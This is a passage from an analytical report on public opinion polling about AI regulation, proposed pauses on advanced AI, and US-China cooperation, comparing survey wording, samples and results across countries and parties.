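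An international agreement would also need countries to lead it, and people trust some much more than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a Pew survey of 25 countries from spring 2025. In the median country, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. People tended to trust their own country most, though Americans trusted the European Union almost as much as their own government (43% and 44%). The low trust in the United States and China is a problem for the body OpenAI suggested in May 2026, which would be led by the United States and include China. The survey doesn't show that people would reject such a body, though, because Pew asked about each power separately, and someone who trusts neither country might like the idea of each monitoring the other.

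Even the preference for safety, the clearest result of the conjoint experiment, depends on what people weigh it against. Stanford HAI also reports a survey by the polling firm Ipsos and Google, in which 58% of respondents across 21 countries thought advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI was more important than protecting affected industries through regulation. Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety in the experiment, but 63% of them chose innovation in the survey, while a majority of Indians, who barely preferred safety in the experiment, chose regulation. Both results could easily be accurate, because the questions were different. The survey question was about protecting industries rather than people, and "medicine" is a more attractive word than "technological innovation".

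### A watchdog and a treaty in Britain

In October 2023, YouGov asked Britons about something much closer to an international monitoring body. The survey was for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 78% supported a global watchdog to regulate AI and 8% opposed it, while 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. The watchdog is a monitoring body in the first section's terms, and the 18-point difference suggests that a fair number of people would accept such a body without an international ban.

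British support for international oversight hardly depended on how people had voted on Brexit, even though the argument over leaving the European Union was largely about sovereignty. The watchdog had the support of 85% of Remain voters and 81% of Leave voters. Leave voters were more likely to support the treaty, by 69% to 60%. Perhaps they saw it as a way to stop something dangerous and not as a transfer of power, in which case British opinion on AI treaties would not follow the usual divide over international institutions. But the poll is three years old, and respondents did not have to consider what Britain would lose if other countries cheated.

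YouGov's next poll for the group, in January 2025, asked about British domestic policy. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that among 2,344 adults, 60% would prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans, 63% would prohibit AI that could recursively improve itself, and 76% supported monitoring large computing clusters. Inspectors would also monitor such clusters under most designs for a verified pause, but here they would be British inspectors in Britain. Support for the national prohibition on smarter-than-human AI matches the 60% support for a treaty fifteen months earlier, so including other countries doesn't seem to make a ban much more or less attractive, though comparing two separate polls can't establish this.

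ControlAI sponsored the poll, so it chose the questions, and it wanted these answers. Its results are similar to those of researchers with less at stake, at least on the general principle of regulating AI. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found in 2024/25 that 72% of adults supported laws to regulate AI.

### Chinese opinion on pausing and on working with America

Chinese respondents in the conjoint experiment may have given the answers that seemed safest, since people in an authoritarian state may do this even in an anonymous survey. It isn't obvious what those answers would be. A cautious respondent would probably favour rules written by the government over rules written by companies, so caution may explain some of that preference of more than 10 points. The preference for national rules is harder to explain by caution, because the Chinese government publicly promotes international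 AI governance, and Xi Jinping announced an initiative on it in October 2023. The design also partly hides respondents' views, because someone who chooses a proposal with three features doesn't reveal which of them they liked.

Nick Corvino and Boshen Li asked more directly about cooperation with the United States in an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities (Corvino and Li, 2024, *Survey*). They recruited the students through online forums that only current students can use. When given the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", 61% disagreed, 26% agreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The format probably lowered the 61% figure, because people tend to agree with statements and the students had to disagree with this one to say that cooperation was necessary.

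Students who think cooperation is necessary may not want it, and may be even less willing to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. The students were also unusually optimistic about AI. 80% expected it to do more good than harm, and only 17% thought it could threaten the human race. Yet 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it. Corvino and Li warn that the answers on regulation and cooperation both match the government's position, and that students had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid.

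Support for a pause was lower. Of the students, 35% favoured pausing the development of large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months, and 43% were against it. An earlier poll by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing, surveyed a broader sample of Chinese respondents. Corvino and Li report that 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. But 91% supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for large models used in social services. Neither pause question mentioned a way to check that other countries had stopped. The simplest reading is that these respondents wanted AI controlled but not halted, and people who see little danger of extinction have little reason to want a halt. Opinion may well have shifted since, given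 how much AI has changed.

*Threat and Opportunity*, a more recent survey by the Carter Center and Emory University, covers Chinese views of relations with the United States in general. It draws on interviews with 2,506 Chinese respondents between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026, a period that overlaps with the conjoint experiment. Respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's security but also as a country China could potentially cooperate with. These mixed views would be consistent with a public that prefers its own government's rules on AI but doesn't rule out shared ones.

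China and the United States were not holding official talks on AI when that survey and the conjoint experiment took place. The last round had been in May 2024, and Trump and Xi did not agree to begin a new dialogue until May 2026, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Chinese respondents who chose national rules in December 2025 were comparing them with an international alternative that hardly existed between China and the United States.

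## How many people support a pause?

About two thirds of Americans support a pause in AI development when pollsters ask only about a pause. When pollsters also offer a slowdown as an option, fewer than a third choose to stop development. None of these polls describes a verified pause, in which several countries stop together and check on each other.

YouGov asked 20,810 adults about a pause in April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Depending on the framing, 58% to 61% supported a pause on some kinds of AI development, and 19% to 23% opposed one. Five newer polls have asked about stopping. Bryson Gillette ran one for the Future of Life Institute. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes another, which the survey company paid for itself. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, tested the Sanders-Casar proposal,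 and the progressive news site Common Dreams reported the result without giving the exact question or naming a sponsor. The other two, both from September 2026, are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Whether to have a "temporary pause", which "some experts have proposed", on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks", until "stronger regulations are in place" | Strongly or somewhat favour; strongly or somewhat oppose; not sure | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
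| Bryson Gillette | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Whether to have an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until there is proof that it is safe | Strongly or somewhat support; neither; strongly or somewhat oppose; not sure | 64% support |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Released 9 September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | Whether to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | Support or oppose | 68% support, 25% oppose |
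| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans | How fast AI development should go | Slowing and stopping, among others | Americans want to slow development but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Which answer comes closest to their view of what AI companies in the US should do | Four, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 23% something else or no answer |

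The differences between 64%, 67% and 68% are too small to be meaningful. Verasight reports a margin of error of 3.1 points, which corresponds to an effective sample of about 1,000 under the earlier formula, down from 1,509. Bryson Gillette's margin of 2.2 points is what the formula gives for 2,000 unweighted interviews, so the true margin is probably larger. The two samples are also of different types. Verasight's panel falls between a probability panel and an opt-in one, because it recruits some members by random selection of addresses and phone numbers and others through online targeting.

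### A pause alone and a pause beside a slowdown

Those three results are surprisingly similar, given how different the policies are. Verasight's pause would end once there were stronger regulations, the Future of Life Institute's would end only with proof of safety, and the Sanders-Casar proposal adds a permanent ban. If respondents were weighing these details, we would expect the proposal with the permanent ban to do worst, but it did slightly better than the others. When Bryson Gillette let people choose between never developing superhuman AI and waiting until it was safe, only 30% chose never, so many of the 68% who supported the Sanders-Casar proposal would probably be content with something less permanent.

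The respondents were also reacting to an outline of the plan. Sanders' office announced it on 3 September as forthcoming legislation, Data for Progress released its poll on 9 September, and the sponsors unveiled the bill two weeks later. The respondents could not have considered the bill's definition of superintelligence or its prison sentences.

Most people do seem to want slower AI development. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, as Balara reported, eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Axios Harris 100 Poll of 2025, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred speed, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. Neither poll offered stopping as an option. Quinnipiac's did, and its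 answers for stopping and slowing down also add up to 77%. The cautious share is therefore about the same in all three polls, which fits the finding in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Offering a halt mostly splits cautious people between stopping and slowing down.

Many people support a pause when it is the only option offered, probably because they compare it with the present pace of AI development. On an invented scale of speed from 0 (a complete halt) to 10 (the present pace), someone whose ideal speed is 4 would support a pause, because a halt is 4 steps from their ideal and the present pace is 6 steps away. If the pollster also offered a slowdown to 5, they would choose that instead, because it is only one step away. Everyone whose ideal speed is below 5 would support a pause offered alone, but only people whose ideal is below 2.5 would choose it over the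 slowdown, even though nobody's ideal speed has changed.

We can estimate how many real respondents are like this. Suppose everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would support Verasight's pause, and nobody outside the cautious 77% would. To reach Verasight's 67%, nearly four in five of the 47% who chose a slowdown (37 points) would also have to support it. A pause would then be the second choice of more than half its supporters. The polls are a year apart and describe the pause differently, so this estimate is rough.

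The year between the two polls probably doesn't explain the gap, because the news was more alarming in September 2026 than in August 2025. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher mentioned earlier, resigned on 8 September, three weeks before Quinnipiac published its poll. In that poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Only 30% wanted to stop new development, so at least 8% were very concerned and still didn't choose a halt. One reason may be that a halt wouldn't keep people from misusing the AI they already have, and 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, against 33% who worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

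The Bryson Gillette survey shows the same thing within one group of respondents. It listed several approaches to AI development and let people support any number of them. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73% and the immediate pause got 64%. Those add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both. A person could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards, but other combinations are harder to defend. Regulating AI like software and regulating it like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before anyone can use it, were both more popular than the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet their most popular approach was heavy regulation. Many respondents evidently approved of any approach that sounded reasonable, or perhaps of whichever approach they were asked about.

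Some respondents also seem to have misread the questions. When Bryson Gillette asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 23% of people rated the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. Some of them may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably meant that extinction would be bad.

If Congress had to vote yes or no on a pause, and the alternative was the present pace, the two-thirds figure would be the relevant one. But legislators can usually amend a bill, and many of the pause's supporters would then choose a slowdown or a testing requirement instead. Quinnipiac's 30% is the better guide to how many would still insist on a halt. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) likewise concludes that most voters prefer safety measures to either an outright ban or no rules at all.

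### Stopping what?

One result doesn't fit this pattern well. Bryson Gillette also asked people to choose a single position on how companies should develop advanced AI, with answers from "never" to "as quickly as possible". It asked this separately about expert-level and superhuman AI.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 40% | 34% |
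| Positions the pollster classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The 64% that the institute publicised with its October 2025 statement is the sum of the first two answers for superhuman AI. By coincidence, 64% also supported the immediate pause, so the two results are easy to confuse.

Even with other answers available, nearly two thirds wanted to hold off on superhuman AI, while only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted to stop developing "powerful AI systems". The most likely explanation is that the two terms make people think of different things. Superhuman AI sounds like something that doesn't exist yet, and waiting for it takes nothing away from anyone. "Powerful AI systems" could include the next version of the chatbot on a respondent's phone. Bryson Gillette's respondents had also just read that superhuman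 AI might outmanoeuvre human organisations and improve itself, and had rated a list of risks and benefits. The phrase "only after confirming that it is safe" may also sound more like ordinary product testing than a halt.

Among the same people, the share who said "never" was 13 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, even though the survey described both as having large benefits. A ban on superintelligence could therefore have quite a different level of support from a pause on everything more powerful than today's models. The Sanders-Casar proposal combines the two, so we can't tell which part the 68% who supported it liked.

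The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to AI and other non-human minds, asked Americans about both slowdowns and bans in a nationally representative online survey in 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used the survey to examine which attitudes predicted support for "soft" regulation, such as slowing development without direct enforcement, and for "strong" regulation, such as banning advanced AI outright. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support both, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to support restrictions.

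Much the same attitudes predict support for a ban as for a slowdown. This would fit with many people answering questions about slowdowns, pauses and bans from one general feeling about how dangerous AI is and whether the government can be relied on to deal with it. The finding on trust in companies also helps explain why restrictions are so popular now, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But the data on what predicts support are from 2023, before most people had much experience of advanced AI.

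### What the questions leave open

It is often unclear who would pause. Quinnipiac asked about AI companies in the United States, so the 30% chose something close to a unilateral pause. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is also American. The Verasight and Bryson Gillette questions named no country, so respondents could have pictured American companies stopping alone or the whole world stopping. How far support depends on China also pausing is a separate question.

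The length of the pause varies even more. The newer polls give conditions for restarting instead of the six months in the 2023 letter. A legislature could meet Verasight's condition, "stronger regulations", by passing a law, perhaps within months. Quinnipiac's condition is that someone can evaluate the safety of the systems, and companies could argue that they already do this before each release. Proof of safety is much harder to meet as a condition, because nobody has agreed on what would count as proof for a system more capable than its makers. A pause on those terms could turn out to be permanent. People who want a short break to write rules and people who never want superintelligence to be built could both have said yes to the Future of Life Institute's question.

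The poll questions include almost nothing about how compliance would be checked. The bill would set up a federal regulator, but neither Verasight's nor Quinnipiac's wording mentions inspectors, monitoring of data centres or penalties for companies that carry on in secret. Respondents presumably assumed that a pause would work, but ensuring that it does is the hardest part of any real agreement.

The questions also don't mention the downsides of a pause. It might delay medicines or lower the value of people's pensions, and it would certainly put some people out of work. Respondents care about at least the first of these, because 83% told Bryson Gillette that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. At least 47% must therefore have given that answer and also supported an immediate pause. We don't know whether they would still support a pause if it delayed cures.

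Quinnipiac did mention a downside in one of its questions. It asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes, while 9% said no. But 77% of the same people wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, so slower development was hardly a downside for most of them.

### Party, sex and age

Support for the Sanders-Casar proposal was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and supporters of third parties, and 63% among Republicans. If each party had about 450 people in the sample, the margin of error on the gap between Democrats and Republicans would be about 6.5 points, so the 9-point difference is probably real. It is small by the standards of American politics, especially for a plan from a democratic socialist and a progressive Democrat. (If the question didn't name them, Republican support could fall once voters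 learn whose bill it is.)

Bryson Gillette found little partisan difference. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans, and a pause was not in either group's top three. Republicans made up 47% of the small group who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible, though.

Sex and age matter more. An estimated 69% of women and 59% of men wanted superhuman AI never or only once it was safe. The age gap was wider, at roughly 76% of people aged 55 and over and 57% of younger adults. These estimates are based on the makeup of the group that held this view, which was 64% of the sample. Women were 55% of the group and are about 51% of American adults, while people aged 55 and over were 45% of the group and are about 38% of adults. Men were about twice as likely as women to want development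 to go ahead under normal business conditions or faster.

The immediate pause was the second most popular approach in households earning under $50,000 and among people who had never used AI tools, and third among women and people without a degree. It wasn't in the top three among men, graduates or households earning more than $100,000. This may be because people who expect little benefit from AI think they have less to lose from a pause.

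The relationship between knowledge of AI and views on its development depends on whether knowledge is tested or self-reported. On the sixteen-question test of what AI can already do, 72% of the highest scorers wanted superhuman AI never or only once it was safe, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development. The lowest scorers' views are the hardest to interpret, because the immediate pause was their second most popular approach, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development.

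## Does support depend on China stopping too, and on being able to check?

American support for caution on AI shrinks when a poll raises the possibility that China could take the lead, though in most polls more people still favor caution than not. No American pollster appears to have asked how much support would recover if China stopped too, or if inspectors could check that it had. This gap matters because the main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown on those grounds.

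A respondent who hears about slowing AI development could picture the United States slowing down alone, the United States and China both promising to slow down, or both doing so while inspectors check. The same person can reasonably give different answers to each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone values a slowdown by both countries at +10 and a slowdown by America alone at −5. They would oppose slowing down alone. If p is the chance that China keeps its promise, an agreement is worth

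10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5,

which is positive only if p is above one third. Someone who gives China a 20% chance of complying would value the agreement at −2 and reject it. If inspections raised that chance to 80%, its value would be +7, and they would accept it unless they strongly disliked having foreign inspectors in American laboratories.

Another person might think American laboratories are the main danger and value even a slowdown by America alone at +3. That person would support an agreement no matter how little they trusted China. So whether someone who distrusts China would support a pause also depends on how bad they think it would be for America to slow down alone.

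### When America slows down alone

Almost all the polling is about the United States acting alone. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September 2026, asked only whether people prioritise safety or innovation. Gallup's question also mentions a drawback of caution (Vigers and Lall), as does an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,040 Americans from June 2024 (reported by TIME). Change Research asked registered voters about the drawbacks of stricter rules in March 2025 and again in April 2026 (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The Politico Poll of September 2026 asked about falling behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

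| Poll | The cautious choice | What it would cost, or the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | Safety | The alternative is innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Maintaining rules for AI safety and data security | Slower development | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute, in TIME | "Taking a careful controlled approach" | The alternative is moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans for care |
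| Change Research, March 2025, in Swartz | Stricter rules at home | American companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules, in every party |
| Change Research, April 2026, in Swartz | Stricter rules | The US may cede its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules; more Republicans for than against |
| Politico Poll, in Goddard | Slowing down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | The US may fall behind | Split |

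The Politico result stands out, and its date doesn't explain why. *Trump and AI* comes from the same week and found a majority of more than six to one for safety, with even Republicans choosing safety by 73% to 18%. Mentioning China isn't enough to explain the result either, since the Fox News poll described earlier mentioned China and eight in ten voters still preferred careful development.

The results probably differ because Fox News respondents could choose careful development and still believe that America would stay ahead. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development, but the question did not mention anyone overtaking the US, and the alternative involved reducing safety rules, which few people want. Politico asked whether falling behind would be acceptable.

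That doesn't explain the majority that Change Research found in April, when its question also raised the loss of America's lead. Voters may find "stricter rules" easier to support than slowing down. People accept strict rules for aircraft without seeing them as a way to reduce flights, and some voters may have expected AI companies to follow the rules and keep their lead. The two results could also be closer than they sound. Swartz and Goddard give no percentages for these answers, so the majority could be as small as 53% and the split as close to it as 49%.

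The Politico Poll also found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. If "split" means that about half would accept falling behind, at least 13% of all respondents saw that possibility and still wouldn't accept falling behind. Some of them may think that an American slowdown might not save anyone if China builds the dangerous system a year later. People who reason this way are the most likely to change their minds if China stops too, so a poll about America alone could understate support for an international pause.

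### The same voters before and after a warning about China

In one survey, the same people answered the same question twice, which shows directly how raising China changes answers. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) describes this May 2024 online survey of 2,000 registered voters. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates conducted it with Gingrich360, former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's company.

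The survey first asked whether people preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. Respondents favored limits by 66% to 19%. They then read that slower development in the United States might hand world leadership in AI to China and its Communist Party. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose China becoming the leader and 36% chose rapid development in the United States. The survey next asked how much they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI. When it then repeated the first question, support for limits fell to 50%, with 33% favoring rapid development.

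Two questions about China cut the lead for limits from 47 points to 17, but speed still lacked a majority. The presentation was also one-sided, since respondents did not read that racing China might be dangerous or that China might slow down too. At least 14% of respondents ended up preferring limits even though they hadn't named rapid American development as the greater risk.

The project's report says that 14% of Americans changed their opinion in favour of rapid development, but that is the net change. More people may have changed their answers, with some moving the other way. The poll also had no comparison group that answered the question twice without hearing about China. Some respondents may have guessed what the pollster wanted, or wondered whether they were supposed to change their answer.

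The results by generation are more revealing.

| Generation | Have no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply | Say China leading is the greater risk | Prefer fastest development, at first | Prefer fastest development, after the questions on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 89% | 49% | 14% | 30% |
| Generation X | 83% | 44% | 16% | 36% |
| Millennials | 65% | 41% | 25% | 33% |
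| Generation Z | 30% | 23% | 34% | 35% |

The two older generations distrusted China most and moved furthest, by 16 and 20 points. The youngest voters, Generation Z, hardly moved. That would fit if the warning worked by reminding people of a distrust they already had. But careless answering could produce much the same pattern, because people who click at random will express trust in the Chinese Communist Party as readily as distrust, and won't move consistently in any direction when the question is repeated. Fewer than 300 respondents can have belonged to Generation Z, so the margin of error for that group is about 6 points or more.

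Party made less difference. Support for the fastest development rose by 16 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, and half of each party still preferred limits at the end.

In 2025, 67% favoured Verasight's temporary pause, almost the same as the 66% who at first wanted limits. If a warning about China also took 16 points off support for the pause, about half would still favour it. This is only a rough guess. The loss could be greater, because a pause would give China more time to catch up than limits would, or smaller, because much has happened since May 2024 to make people more worried about AI itself.

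### How much do Americans mind losing the lead?

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but for many of them it isn't a priority. Vigers and Lall found that 79% consider it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found a similar total: 77% said it was at least somewhat important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. That total includes 43% who called it extremely or very important and 34% who called it somewhat important. Another 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Presumably, the people who called it somewhat important would give up the lead most easily if they got something in return.

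A survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gives some idea of what they might want in return. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Labow adds that Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about human control but differed over competition with other countries.

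These were separate ratings, so nobody had to give up one aim for another. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey that also used separate ratings, in which guardrails on AI were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. (Its sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, represents musicians, actors and writers whose work AI threatens.) A high rating for safety shows that people care about it, but not that they would accept a Chinese lead to get it, and the Politico Poll suggests that many of them wouldn't.

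Age divides Americans on the importance of leading in AI more than anything else Pew measured. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% said leading was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. RAND also found that the importance people gave to American leadership rose with age. But older people are also the most worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

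Older Americans therefore have the strongest reasons both to slow AI down and to fear the US doing so alone. In principle, an agreement that bound China would suit them better than anyone else, but they are also the least likely to believe that China would keep it.

Women are more cautious about advanced AI than men are, and Pew found that they are also less likely to consider leading in AI extremely or very important (36% of women, compared with 50% of men).

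Any question about losing the lead also assumes that the United States has one, and few Americans say it does. When Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% said China, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and a third were not sure. Scher and colleagues' figure of six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up implies that the United States is ahead.

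This mistake could push answers in either direction. Someone who thinks China is already winning may feel that America has no lead to lose, or that it must not stop even for a day. But the same belief is a good reason to want a joint pause, which would hold back the country they think is ahead. Respondents might answer quite differently if a pollster told them which country was ahead, and this would be worth testing.

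### When both countries hold back

The best American evidence on support for making sacrifices to cooperate with China is old, dating from June 2018. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes an experiment in which researchers then at the University of Oxford had YouGov ask Americans whether they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should try hard to work with China to avoid such a race, even if that meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The examples of cooperation were joint work between laboratories and common safety standards.

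On average, people weakly agreed both with cooperating with China and with outspending it. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, which is close to zero, so whether someone wanted to cooperate barely predicted whether they wanted to outspend. The agree/disagree format may explain some of this, but people may also have meant both answers, since a government can build up its own forces while it negotiates.

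The experiment also tested whether arguments changed people's answers. Randomly assigned groups first read a short news article, while a comparison group read none. One article argued for staying ahead of China. Two warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%, but it did not clearly raise support for cooperation. The two warnings were so similar that it is hard to say why only one had a clear effect, and the result needs to be repeated before anyone bases a campaign on it.

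The same survey, from 2018, also asked Americans whether they expected cooperation, as distinct from wanting it. They estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on each of five AI problems. The average answer was below 50% for all five, ranging from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48% for making AI systems share human values.

A newer poll, run by the AI Policy Institute in June 2024, came closer to asking about a halt by every country. It asked how the United States should use its advantage in AI. Half of voters wanted to use it to keep every country, including the United States, from building a powerful AI system, through strict safety rules and testing, TIME reported. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The institute campaigns for a more cautious path, and the cautious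 option could also appeal to hawks, because America would stay strong and make the rules. Respondents could choose it without trusting China or giving it anything. The result is evidence that Americans prefer restraint by everyone to a race, but not that they would accept a bargain between equals.

Many Americans would like to slow China's AI development without needing its agreement. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority supported slowing Chinese AI development, and in the 2024 poll that TIME reported, 63% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, with 14% opposed. Export controls are also the measure on which the parties differ most in the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, with 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in favour. An agreement to slow down together would also hold China back, but its disadvantage for supporters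 of export controls is that America would have to slow down too.

General attitudes towards China leave room for an agreement. In a July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, 53% of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% a year earlier. Most of the change came from Democrats and independents, while Republicans still preferred to limit China's rise. Republicans responded better to a question that stressed shared problems. *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington’s tougher approach*, which Collitt, Jao and Tsai (2026) wrote for the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, reports that 63% of Republicans and 59% of all Americans wanted their government to work more closely with China's on diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries. An AI agreement could be presented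 either as friendly cooperation or as work on a shared problem.

American Compass' *Disfavored Nation*, a report on a May 2026 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, found that most regard China as an adversary or a competitor. That doesn't rule out an agreement, because countries need arms control with rivals rather than friends. The harder problem is whether Americans think a rival would keep its word.

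### Would they believe that China had stopped?

In a May 2024 survey reported by America's New Majority Project, about 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. Another 14% had some trust, and 4% had a great deal. Distrust was high in both parties, at 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats.

The share with no trust at all is probably too high. The only answers offered were "great deal of trust", "somewhat trust" and "no trust", so a person with a little trust had to choose between the last two. The question also named the Communist Party rather than China or its government, and came right after one about China overtaking America. With a "not much trust" option and more neutral wording, the share would surely have been lower, but the overall finding would very likely have been the same.

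This is bad news for an agreement that relies on promises, but it could be good or bad for one with inspections. Some of the 74% would refuse to sign anything with Beijing, while others would sign if Americans could inspect Chinese data centres. Respondents weren't asked which they would do, so we don't know how large either group is.

The University of Maryland study described earlier comes closest to answering this question. In it, 74% of respondents supported a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons after considering the objection that restraint could give enemies an advantage, which most of them found convincing. So a large majority can take the risk of cheating seriously and still want an internationally enforced ban. But people may think autonomous weapons have no peaceful use, whereas a pause on advanced AI would also delay products they like.

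Mutual inspection would also bring Chinese officials into American companies, which may be hard to accept. In Fathom's survey, support for international cooperation fell by 13 points when it required the United States to cede control. Inspection could win over people who want proof that China has stopped, but lose people who don't want foreigners in American laboratories. Without a direct test, it is unclear whether inspection would raise or lower support overall.

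A split-sample experiment could settle much of this at modest cost. Pollsters would randomly give respondents one of four questions:

- a pause that names no country
- an American pause whatever China does
- a pause that the United States and China both promise to keep
- the same joint pause, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's data centres

The difference in support between the American pause and the joint promise would show how much reciprocity matters, and the difference between the joint promise and the inspected pause would show the net effect of inspection. Comparing the American pause with the one that names no country would also help show what Verasight's respondents had in mind.

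With 1,200 people per question, the margin of error on the difference between any two questions would be about 4 points before weighting. Four groups of that size would require 4,800 interviews, less than a quarter of the number YouGov conducted for its April 2023 question on a pause. A fifth group could read about chips that report their own location instead of visiting inspectors, which would help separate the desire for proof from the dislike of foreign officials.

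## How far does the wording of the question move the answer?

Judging by the few proper tests, small changes of wording seem to move answers about AI by less than ten points. Changing the alternatives offered to respondents can move answers by 40 points. The clearest example is the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to one alternative by 46 points but preferred a different alternative to the ban by 45.

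### One ban, two opponents

The AI Policy Institute described three approaches to regulation and asked respondents to choose between them, two at a time. Under "no regulation", only users of AI would be held responsible for illegal activity, and AI companies would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to prevent people from making bioweapons and AI from evading human control. The third approach, a ban, would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until further research proved such systems safe.

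| Pair | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% guardrails, 21% ban | 13% |

Support for the ban falls by 42 points when the alternative it is paired with changes, although the ban is described almost identically in both pairs. Support falls from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

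All 1,007 respondents apparently answered all three pairs. The methodology in the AI Policy Institute's report mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people would have seen different versions. But the full results give a separate number of respondents only for two questions about voting and party, which went to part of the sample, and not for the three pairs. If everyone did answer all three, at least 42% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. That is two thirds of those who chose it over no regulation.

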